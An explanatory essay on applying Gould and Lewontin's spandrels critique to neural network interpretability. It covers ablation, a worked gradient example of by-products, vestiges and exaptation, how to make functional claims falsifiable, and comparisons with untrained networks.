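# Adaptationist explanations of neural network mechanisms and the spandrels critique

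## What it means to say a network has a mechanism because it reduces loss

An adaptationist explanation of part of a neural network is that the network has that part because it improves training performance. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to French text might explain that the network has it because recognising French helps to predict the next word. Biologists explain hearts and eyes in much the same way. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that fellow biologists used such explanations too readily, since a feature may be a by-product of something else, and the same objection applies to explanations of networks.

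A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its adjustable numbers are its weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Training starts from random weights and repeats the gradient step. In each step, the computer calculates every weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight is useful. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy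 of the weights saved partway through training. A component is any identifiable part of the trained network: a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), a layer, a direction in activation space, or a circuit made of these.

The standard experiment on a finished network is ablation, which means overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. The simplest replacement value is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Researchers therefore also use the component's average over some set of inputs, its value on a different input, or whichever constant leaves the loss lowest.

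### Four claims in one sentence

"The network does this because it reduces the loss" can mean any of the following:

- The component affects the output.
- Removing the component now raises the loss. This is a claim about present use.
- Training built the component because of that effect. This is an origin claim.
- No other solution would have served as well.

One intervention is enough to show that a neuron affects the output. A neuron may respond to French and still have no effect, because the rest of the network may ignore it, but if overwriting the neuron changes the output, it has an effect. Philosophers of biology call this a causal role, and it is a very weak requirement. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, stress that any effect on the surrounding system counts, including harmful ones. Their cautionary example is ENCODE, a genome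 project that claimed 80.4% of the human genome consists of "functional elements". The project had catalogued biochemical activity but had not shown that deleting most of those elements would harm the organism.

Showing that a component currently reduces loss requires measuring the loss itself, on data like the training data, with and without the component. A score on one chosen task is a weaker substitute. Even then, ablation can mislead because other components respond to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Downstream, they found neurons that reduce the margin for the correct verdict in the intact model. One of these, in Google's Gemma 2, normally contributes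 −2.1 nats (units of log-probability) to that margin, but as much as +3.9 when the experimenters push the main neurons' signal far enough in the opposite direction. Deleting the main neurons therefore also weakens the opposition to the correct verdict, so the drop in performance understates what the main neurons did.

The braking neuron is a good example of a component with a clear effect and no obvious use. It makes the model worse on this task. It may still lower the loss over the whole training set, for instance by reducing overconfidence on other inputs, but we can't tell from a true/false task whether it does.

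*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats a component's causal importance as conditional on what else remains available. If removing a head raises loss by 0.1, that figure therefore measures the head's importance given the other components currently available. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient, the researcher Naomi Saphra warned that interventions put a network into conditions it may not be robust to, and that it can then behave erratically whether or not it normally relies on the removed component.

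An origin claim needs evidence about the history of training. Linquist and colleagues make a corresponding distinction in biology between a maintenance function (selection now weeds out damage to the trait) and an origin function (past selection shaped the trait for its role). They hold that experiments can often confirm a maintenance function, while biologists can only infer an origin function. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, agree that the difference is historical, but they allow a possible exception for evolution that happens under observation, as in Richard Lenski's laboratory experiments. Network training is much closer to Lenski's experiments than to the fossil record, because researchers can save checkpoints as often as they like and run the training again with something changed. Some model suites, such as Pythia, described in *Understanding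 AI from the Inside* (2026), make their checkpoints public.

Two kinds of evidence bear on origin. The first is timing. If a structure formed because of some effect, the two should appear together during training. The second, which is better evidence, comes from interfering with training, for example by blocking the effect and seeing whether the structure still forms. Most published work provides neither. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability researchers mostly study what computations a model performs and leave aside why they developed.

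The claim that no other solution would have served as well is the most demanding, and people usually make it without noticing. It requires comparing the mechanism with alternatives, either by retraining from other seeds or by deriving the best solution mathematically. The work that Biderman and colleagues review gives reason for caution. In one study, the broad mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the components that carried it out fluctuated. In other settings, even the broad mechanism varied. Training may well have built a mechanism because it lowered the loss, even if a different one would have lowered it just as far. In that case, the reduction in loss explains why the network has some mechanism for the task, but not why it has this particular one.

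### Selection of a thing, selection for a property

Origin claims depend on what "because" means, and the usual tool for interpreting it comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In a 1984 essay, quoted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), he describes his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the toy is shaken, balls of different sizes settle at different levels, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so shaking sorts the balls by colour as well. The balls the toy selects for the bottom level are both small and black, but it selects *for* smallness only. There is selection *of* black balls but no selection *for* blackness, because colour doesn't affect whether a ball gets through a hole.

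Hearts are a similar case. They pump blood and make a thumping noise, and every animal whose heart does one has a heart that does the other. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) defines selection for a trait so that it occurs only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. By this definition, there was selection for pumping blood but not for making the noise.

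Sober was replying to a book by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them natural selection selected for, because selection has no mind and so cannot tell them apart. Sober answers that the distinction doesn't require a mind. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by leaving out each in turn. Biologists can do the same with correlated genes by disabling one, then the other, then both. Although the experimenter has a mind, the experiment reveals a causal fact about a mindless process.

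Gradient descent differs from natural selection, which acts on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Training changes one network, with no rivals or descendants, by adjusting each weight according to its own gradient. Sober's distinction still applies, because it requires only that what a structure does now and how it came to be there be separate questions, and they are separate in both cases.

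### A by-product in numbers

In a small enough network, one line of calculus can show the distinction between "of" and "for". Suppose an input x feeds one hidden unit, h = w·x, which feeds two outputs. Output A equals h and is trained to match x. Output B equals 0.7h. B has no training target, and the 0.7 is left over from the random starting weights. The loss is L = ½(A − x)².

Training starts at w = 0, with x = 1 and a step size of 0.5. The gradient is then w − 1, so each step halves the distance between w and 1.

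| Step | w | Loss | B's response to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.008 | 0.613 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

B ends up tracking the input perfectly, although B appears nowhere in the loss. The chain rule shows why. The gradient on w is a sum over the routes by which w can affect the loss:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂w) + (∂L/∂B)(∂B/∂w)

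The loss does not depend on B, so ∂L/∂B is zero and the second term vanishes. All of the change in w therefore came through A. There was selection for a response in A but only selection of a response in B, even though the two responses rise together throughout training.

The whisky-and-ice procedure shows that the network doesn't need B, although someone who saw only the finished network would see a readout that follows x exactly and could easily come up with a reason for it. If B is deleted before training, w still climbs to 1, but if A is removed from the loss instead, w and B both stay at 0. In the finished network, overwriting B doesn't change the loss, while overwriting h with zero returns it to 0.5.

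A by-product can grow even if it does some harm. In biology, when a gene has two effects, selection for the helpful one can spread the harmful one too. Suppose the loss also contains a small penalty on B, 0.05·B², and the 0.7 stays fixed. Training now settles at w ≈ 0.95, which leaves B at about 0.67. B reaches almost its full size despite the penalty because the gain through A is so much larger. If training can also adjust the 0.7, that weight has its own gradient, which shrinks it towards zero while w goes to 1. So a harmful by-product lasts when training has no separate weight it can adjust to remove it, and much of the argument about real networks is about whether such a weight exists.

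In real networks, a component usually affects the loss through thousands of routes, few of which contribute exactly zero. The extent to which it was "built for A" therefore depends on how much each route contributed, and when.

### Adaptation, by-product, vestige and exaptation

The same two-output network gives an example of each of the four terms that the rest of the subject depends on.

An **adaptation** is a component that training produced because its effects lowered the loss. This is Sober's definition for organisms, with lower loss in place of reproductive success. The hidden unit h is an adaptation for producing A. The definition concerns why the unit formed, so h would still be an adaptation if it later became useless.

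A **by-product**, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel, results from something else that training produced or designers built in, rather than from its own effect on the loss. B's response to x is an example. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, may be a real example, though this is disputed.

A **vestige** is a mechanism that remains after it has stopped lowering the loss. Suppose someone removes A from the loss after training. The gradient on w is now zero, so w stays at 1 indefinitely. But if weight decay takes 1% off the weight at each step, w falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and to almost nothing after 1,000.

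The usual example from real networks is the selective neuron in an image classifier, which responds strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that stopping a network from forming these neurons during training improves its performance, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. Biderman and colleagues credit a 2023 study with tracing them to early training, and they call selectivity both a "vestigial remnant" and a "side effect". These are different diagnoses, because a vestige must have been useful once. Finding that a structure forms early and does damage later does not show whether it was ever useful.

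An **exaptation** is the use of a structure for something other than what it first formed for. If we train the small network on A as before and then change the task so that B must match x, training has little left to do because B already responds at 0.7. A realistic case would be a language model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, if it relied on a direction that had formed earlier because a passage's tone helps to predict its next word.

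Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba, who introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982, also applied it to features that selection had not shaped before they became useful. Brunet and colleagues prefer to call these features preaptations. In their narrower usage, h is an exaptation because it formed for A, while the 0.7 that arose by chance is a preaptation. The broader usage is enough for most purposes, but the narrower one is a reminder that a useful part may have had no earlier function.

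Ablating h after the switch to B raises the loss. This shows that the network now uses h, but it is no evidence that h formed for A.

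## The spandrels critique in biology and its transfer to neural networks

Biologists have argued for decades about the mistake of inferring that a feature arose for the purpose it serves now. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of habitually making this mistake.

Gould and Lewontin begin with the central dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Mosaicists filled all four spaces with designs that suit them very well. An evangelist sits in the wide upper part, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow end. Putting a dome on rounded arches produces these triangles whether or not anyone wants pictures there, but a visitor could easily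 conclude that the builders made them to hold the evangelists. The artists even divided the dome's circles of figures into quarters to match the triangles, although the dome itself is round.

Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to a way of arguing about particular cases. They named it after Dr Pangloss, the Voltaire character who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

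### How an adaptive story avoids refutation

Gould and Lewontin criticise studies that divide an organism into traits and then find a use for each. The division itself can be wrong. The human chin, for example, is only the place where two growth fields of the jaw meet, and Gould and Lewontin say that treating it as a separate trait led biologists to get its origin backwards. It is just as tempting to treat a neuron as a separate unit. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a network at the wrong level if the neurons involved keep changing.

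When a part does its job worse than it could, an adaptationist can call the flaw a compromise between competing demands and so still count it as good design. The suggestion that the braking neuron in Gemma 2 might lower the loss on other inputs is an untested explanation of this kind.

When one proposed use fails, biologists sometimes replace it with another. They once explained the zigzag edges of some clam shells as a way to strengthen the shell, and later as a sieve to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer explanation may be true, but worry that the failure of one use only ever prompts a search for another. A neural network researcher can do the same. If ablating an attention head leaves the loss unchanged, the researcher might propose that other heads compensate. If removing those heads too changes nothing, the researcher might propose that the head matters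 only on rare inputs. Either explanation could be true, but the researcher should say in advance which result would make them stop looking for a use.

Their best example of a plausible explanation being accepted without proof is a study of mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The males attacked the dummy less each time, and their aggression towards their own mates fell to almost nothing. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, because he might end up raising another male's chicks. But the males would also have become less aggressive if they had learned to recognise the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When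 other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, they found no aggression towards mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in that species, and concluded that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory.

An equivalent of the missing control is easy to run on a network. Suppose a neuron fires on the French passages in a test set, and a researcher concludes that it detects French. If those are also the only passages with accented letters, the obvious control is to test the neuron on English text full of words like "café" and "naïve".

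### The rival explanations

Gould and Lewontin list five alternatives to direct adaptation. All of them have counterparts in networks, although some fit better than others.

In a finite population, a gene variant can spread or disappear by luck, a process called genetic drift. A new variant with a selective advantage s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established, so a variant with a 1% advantage is lost about 98% of the time. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, expresses the balance between selection and drift as Nₑ·s, the effective population size multiplied by the strength of selection. Drift matters most when this product is small.

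A network has no population, but it does have random starting weights and a random selection of examples at each step. We can make a rough counterpart to Nₑ·s. Suppose the average gradient on one weight stays at g, while the gradients from individual examples scatter around it with standard deviation σ. With B examples per step and a step size of η, the average gradient moves the weight by ηgT over T steps. Sampling noise moves it by about ησ√(T/B). The ratio of the two is:

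g√(TB)/σ

With g = 0.001, σ = 1 and B = 100, this ratio reaches 1 only after 10,000 steps. Until then, the weight's movement mostly reflects which examples happened to be sampled. Random weights can also look meaningful. Biderman and colleagues point to studies in which sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's activity into features) and saliency maps (which highlight influential parts of an input) gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks.

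A part can change as a by-product of selection on something connected to it. Within a species, brain size often scales with body size to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, and many biologists looked for an advantage in that relationship. Gould and Lewontin cite a calculation for mice in which selection on body size alone produces a power of 0.35. More recently, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which human brain size is a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles. In that model, bigger brains are typically beneficial early in human evolution and slightly harmful later, so a by-product can be useful or harmful.

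In networks, shared weights can link an unneeded response to a needed one, as in the two-output example. The architecture can also force a by-product. In standard attention, the weights a head assigns to earlier positions must add up to one, so the head has to attend to some of them even when none of them is useful.

Selection can spread a trait without making a population better adapted. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. It spreads quickly, but if food is limited the extra young die and the population is no better off. Similarly, when a network memorises random errors in its training data, its training loss falls but its performance on new data does not improve.

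A trait can also suit its environment without selection having produced that particular fit. Many sponges and corals have shapes that suit the local current because the current shaped them as they grew. Similarly, a language model can match the style of a prompt while its weights stay fixed. Training presumably created the ability to adjust, but not this particular match.

The land snail *Cerion* tends to have a white, thick and squat shell on windy, rocky coasts. It has at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection can explain why the shells are white, thick and squat, but there may be no advantage that explains why different islands have different combinations. Similarly, a neural network can have several solutions with equal loss, and the seed and early training steps determine which one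 a run reaches.

Existing parts can later acquire a use, as the spandrels did. Gould and Lewontin give a biological example. Many clams have a branching chevron pattern that usually has no apparent function and is often hidden. In one flattened species, the pattern forms translucent windows in the shell, and algae that live with the clam grow underneath them. The windows are useful to that species, but their usefulness doesn't explain why the pattern is so common among clams. A fine-tuned network that relies on a direction from its earlier training is a similar case.

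Vestiges need adding to the list. Gould and Lewontin touch on them when they say that the human body is imperfect for walking upright because so much of it evolved for life on four legs, but they don't give them a separate entry. These explanations lead to different expectations about a training run:

| Explanation | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Direct adaptation | The structure forms as its effect starts to lower the loss, and does not form if you block that effect |
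| Chance | Similar structures appear in untrained networks, or come and go between seeds with no change in loss |
| By-product | The structure forms even if you block its own effect, and disappears if you remove what it depends on |
| Selection without adaptation | Loss falls on the training data but not on new data |
| Adaptation without selection | The match to an input appears while the weights are fixed |
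| Equally good solutions | Different seeds produce different mechanisms with the same loss |
| Later use | The structure existed before its present use |
| Vestige | Removing the structure raises the loss early in training but not later |

More than one row can apply to the same component. Training may produce a component as a by-product and refine it once it becomes useful, so researchers should specify which stage a claim about its origin covers.

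### Should adaptive explanations come first?

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied to the critique in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), where he defended the programme by its results. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, he credits the question "What is the function of a given structure or organ?" with every advance in physiology for centuries. That is an exaggeration, but the question has certainly been productive. Biderman and colleagues retell the story of Darwin's orchid, whose nectar lies at the end of a spur almost 30 cm long. Darwin reasoned in 1862 that something had to pollinate it and predicted a moth in Madagascar with a long enough proboscis. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. This is impressive support for adaptive thinking as a way to discover what a structure does now, but it doesn't establish how the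 spur became so long.

Mayr also replied that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately rest on natural selection, so they are legitimate forms of adaptationism. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, calls this reply sensible if adaptation is the only thing you want to explain, and outrageous otherwise. A network researcher could similarly argue that gradient descent on the loss produced all the learned weights, so the loss explains everything in them. Training did produce B's response in the two-output network, but an explanation that stopped there would miss that the response formed because of A.

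Daniel Dennett goes further than Mayr in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, comparing adaptationist biology to reverse engineering, in which you take apart an unfamiliar machine and assume its parts are there for a reason. He also disputes the example of St Mark's. The triangles are, strictly speaking, pendentives, and since there are other ways to support a dome, he argues that the builders chose these partly because they made good surfaces for mosaics. Gould replied in 1997 that geometry determines the number and rough shape of the spaces, whatever the builders' reasons for using pendentives. He added that biology still needs a word for features that begin as by-products.

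Both men have a point, because they are answering different questions. Once you decide to put a dome on four arches, you can't avoid the triangular spaces between them, but you can decide against the arches. Similarly, attention weights that must add up to one force a head to attend to something, but engineers chose that rule and could choose another.

Dennett also claims that biology cannot do without adaptationist thinking. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, is unimpressed by this. Kant once declared that nobody would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws, and Darwin did so within seventy years. Godfrey-Smith thinks much of the dispute comes from running together three positions:

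- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that it can explain and predict most of what evolves.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
- Methodological adaptationism recommends looking for adaptations as a way to organise research.

None of these positions implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory position without the empirical one, since Dawkins is untroubled by the theory that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. He can accept that theory as long as selection explains the eye. Similarly, you could believe that most of a language model's neurons do nothing useful and still think that training to reduce the loss explains its ability to write French.

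The positions also need different evidence. Godfrey-Smith would test the empirical position by checking whether a model based on selection fits better than equally complex models based on other factors. For networks, the equivalent test is whether knowing the loss and the data predicts a component better than knowing the architecture and starting weights in equal detail. The methodological position depends more on its track record as a way of doing research. The method can succeed even when adaptive hypotheses fail, because a departure from the expected optimum may be the first sign of another cause.

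Novick accepts that the three positions are logically separate, but argues that the empirical and methodological ones lose their force without the explanatory one. The argument depends on which alternatives a trait is compared with. Selection may fully explain why a trait exists rather than the other variants that were available, but not why it exists rather than variants that never arose, because selection never had those variants to work on. Treating selection as the whole explanation therefore assumes that only the first comparison matters.

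Explanations of networks benefit a lot from stating the contrast. The loss may explain why a network has a French neuron rather than no way to recognise French, but explaining why it has one French neuron rather than a pattern spread over a hundred neurons probably requires something about the architecture, the optimizer or the seed. Novick's conclusion that adaptationism should be abandoned altogether is harder to accept. Novick admits that the argument has the form of a "No True Scotsman", since it doesn't count the modest versions as adaptationism. Researchers can still begin by asking how a component helps reduce the loss, as long as they don't treat that as the only question.

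### The critique reaches machine learning

Kim's paper describes adaptationist reasoning in neuroscience, where researchers often explain the brain's signals as an efficient code. Horace Barlow, who proposed the idea, originally stressed that sensory neurons should compress information, representing the natural environment with as few impulses as possible. Decades later he decided that he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy was important too, but he still credited natural selection with the result. Kim does not object to the revision, but an efficiency argument that can accommodate both compression and redundancy is very hard to refute. Kim says that historical explanations have the same weakness, since you can always describe a feature as the result of something that happened earlier. The claim that a feature is a by-product can therefore also be a just-so story, and it needs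 its own evidence.

Machine learning researchers who draw on biology have usually cited the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra quotes him in her 2023 essay for The Gradient, which makes much the same complaint as Gould and Lewontin without mentioning them. She uses "interpretability creationism" to mean explaining a finished model while ignoring how it developed. In one of her examples, language models' internal representations of two words are closer together when the words are close in a sentence's grammatical structure. Word frequencies alone could produce this pattern, even if the models have not learned grammar, because grammatical neighbours such as "football" and "match" also often occur together.

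Saphra also describes nearly making the mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from many seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in different regions of the loss surface. But one cluster could also have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other, in which case the clusters would have reflected only training speed. The finished models were consistent with both explanations, but the checkpoints largely supported the first. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it during training, although some others did move to the better cluster.

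She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model at several checkpoints, both early and late. She cautions that watching training cannot establish a cause without an intervention, and that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, don't need the training history. In her 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, she adds that differences between runs can be useful evidence. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many seeds, with everything else held the same, they are probably linked.

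Biderman, Saphra and colleagues turn this into a research programme. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training finishes, then to correct runs that are going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They warn that even a successful prediction can leave the cause unknown, as when it comes from a curve fitted to past runs. Their preferred example of good practice is the prediction that models are more likely to memorise data they see later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Gould and Lewontin might have been suspicious of a hypothesis that was kept after failing its first test, but keeping it was acceptable because the later experiments could also have failed.

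### How far the comparison holds

Researchers can save, repeat and alter a network's training run, which lets them test claims about how its features originated in ways that most biologists cannot. In some experiments, they have changed when a structure forms to see whether the timing of a later ability changes too. They also know the formula for the loss, whereas biologists often have to estimate what helped an animal survive in an environment that no longer exists.

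Repeating a run has complications, though, because you have to decide what to keep the same. Biderman and colleagues make this point about tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Asking what usually happens when you reshuffle the data and retrain is different from asking how one particular example affected one particular model. Claims about a structure's origin have the same ambiguity, because they could be about why most runs form the structure or why one run formed it in a particular place.

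You can't tell from the formula for the loss which examples a component helps with, because the loss is an average over all of them. Developers also usually train a chatbot in stages, first to predict text and then to produce answers that people prefer, so anyone explaining one of its components has to specify which stage's loss they mean.

A deeper mismatch concerns what corresponds to evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that what evolves is the field's population of algorithms. Researchers publish different designs and copy parts of each other's, and some parts become more common while others die out. Training a single network is then more like the development of one animal, as when blood vessels grow towards tissue that needs oxygen. In Gould and Lewontin's terms, ordinary training would be adaptation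 without selection. Their warning against confusing present use with origin still applies, but the origin may lie in the field's history or in the network's training. A network has attention heads because people found that designs with attention worked well, but training determines what a particular head does.

Natural selection can remove a gene's harmful side effect only after a mutation that suppresses it happens to appear. Gradient descent doesn't depend on such a chance event if it has a separate weight to adjust, as in the example with a penalty on B. Harmful by-products should therefore be rarer in networks than in animals, at least where the harm raises the training loss. This is a reason to give adaptive explanations somewhat more initial credit for networks than Gould and Lewontin gave them in biology.

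Surviving training is weak evidence that a structure does anything, because training may leave harmless by-products in place. In animals, selection may shrink a useless organ because maintaining and carrying it takes energy. A useless direction in a network may not raise the loss, and without weight decay it can persist.

Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely share checkpoints from proprietary models, and that researchers can even more rarely examine more than one training run of a large model. Claims about why mechanisms arose in the largest models therefore often depend on experiments with much smaller ones, and on the assumption that the same explanation holds at the larger size.

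## Stating a functional claim so that it can fail, and ruling out chance patterns

The tawny-flanked prinia is a small African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. According to Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, early European naturalists decided from casual observation, without comparisons or experiments, that the markings were camouflage, which doesn't explain why each female's pattern is different. Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that the markings are signatures that help a prinia tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest. If he was right, markings should differ more between females in species that such parasites favour than in other species, and a species that settles on an island without parasites should gradually lose its individual markings. Ornithologists have since observed both.

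The camouflage account was a just-so story, a term critics took from Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the elephant got its trunk. Its supporters fitted it to the eggs after seeing them, never said what observation would count against it, and accepted it because it sounded right. *Adaptationism* (Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews, 2002) points out that storytelling is an inherent part of science, because every hypothesis starts as a story. The mistake is to accept the story without enough evidence. Researchers can reasonably guess that a neuron exists to detect French, provided someone then tries to prove the guess wrong.

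### Turning an explanation into predictions

A researcher might claim that a neuron detects French, which helps the model predict the next word. If the neuron also fires on Spanish, the researcher could change the claim to say that it detects Romance languages. To prevent this, the researcher can write down predictions before running the tests. The numbers below are invented, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

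| Part of the claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the neuron acts | It is active on at least 90% of new French passages and at most 2% of others | It fires on English passages that contain "café" and "naïve" |
| What ablation changes | Loss on French text rises by at least 0.05 nats per token | The rise is smaller, or ablating random neurons of similar activity does as much |
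| What ablation leaves alone | Loss on other text changes by less than 0.0001 nats per token | Loss on other text moves by more than that in either direction |
| What switching it on does | French words become more likely after an English prompt | The probabilities don't move towards French |

The limit in the third row is very strict because the training loss is an average over all tokens. If 1% of the tokens are French, a rise of 0.05 in the loss on French text adds only 0.0005 to the overall loss. A change of 0.005 on the other 99% would affect the overall loss about ten times as much. So a neuron could easily pass the French test and still do more harm than good, if ablating it slightly improved the predictions on everything else. Measuring such a small change takes a lot of text. If the change varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes about 6 million tokens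 to bring the standard error down to 0.00002.

The researcher should also test the neuron on text that wasn't used to find it. Someone who screens 10,000 neurons for a response to French at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about 500 to pass by chance.

In *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven* (2002), a commentary on Andrews and colleagues, the psychologist Mark Schaller complains that evolutionary explanations of things everybody already knew are of little use to psychologists. He prefers explanations that also predict something unexpected. For example, one account of why older men tend to prefer younger women also predicted that teenage boys would prefer older women, which turned out to be true. For the French neuron, we might predict what happens when an English article quotes a French sentence. The neuron should switch on shortly after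 the quotation begins, and ablating it should make predictions worse inside the quotation but not after it.

### What biologists ask of an adaptation

Andrews and colleagues discuss which standards of evidence could identify an adaptation, and Schaller took up one of them, special design. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, treat special design as one of two essential features of an adaptation, the other being that the trait increases fitness or did so in the past. They credit the biologist George Williams with the usual signs of special design: extreme efficiency, subtle complexity, high specialisation, and emergence in every member of a species.

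Fitness has a good counterpart in the training loss, which researchers can measure directly. Specialisation also carries over well, and the first and third rows of the table give tests for it. Universality is easy to check in a small network by retraining it from other seeds, but it is limited evidence of function, because anything the architecture forces on a network will also appear in every run. Judging efficiency requires a separate calculation of how well the job could be done. Complexity is the least helpful sign, since even an untrained network has millions of interacting weights.

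Andrews and colleagues also argue that researchers should test the adaptive hypotheses and systematically reject them before calling a trait a spandrel or an exaptation. They had accused Gould of giving no criteria for recognising his alternatives to adaptation, a charge that *Lack of evidentiary criteria for exaptations?* (2003) rejects. Their demand is reasonable when researchers can't observe the past, but it gives them no point at which to stop testing, since somebody can always think of another possible use. Network researchers can do better, because they can look for positive evidence that a pattern is a by-product. The easiest way is to check whether the pattern is present in an untrained network.

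### Comparing with untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, called latents, and describes the network's activity at each token as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description of it. The model then gets examples with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

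The team used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on entry) left in place
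- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

They scored 100 latents per autoencoder, using Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer they tested, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Earlier work had found clear differences in other models. The same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones, and autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones.

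The control suggests why a random network scores so well. Random weights still turn the same word into much the same activity each time, so a latent can pick out that word, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. In one randomised model, a latent responded to "small", and the language model described it as marking adjectives of size. In the control, the same word produced different activity each time, so there was no consistent pattern to find. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, but latents in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were both widely spread and well described.

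An untrained network has gone through no gradient steps, so no pattern in it can be there because it lowered the loss. If a trained network shows a pattern only as strongly as an untrained one does, the architecture, the random weights and the text are enough to produce it, and the evidence gives no reason to credit the loss as well. But matching scores don't mean that the two networks contain the same features, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders miss what training adds. The trained network may also use the pattern now, because it may have come to rely on something that was there from the start.

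*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for how many there were. The test for networks runs the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised copies, then counts the copies that do at least as well:

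p = (1 + number of copies that match or beat the real network) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, identified whether a film review was favourable far better than guessing. But none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised BERTs, although the later layers showed a trend towards a difference. Presumably a random mixture of word vectors still reveals whether a review contains "terrible". For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

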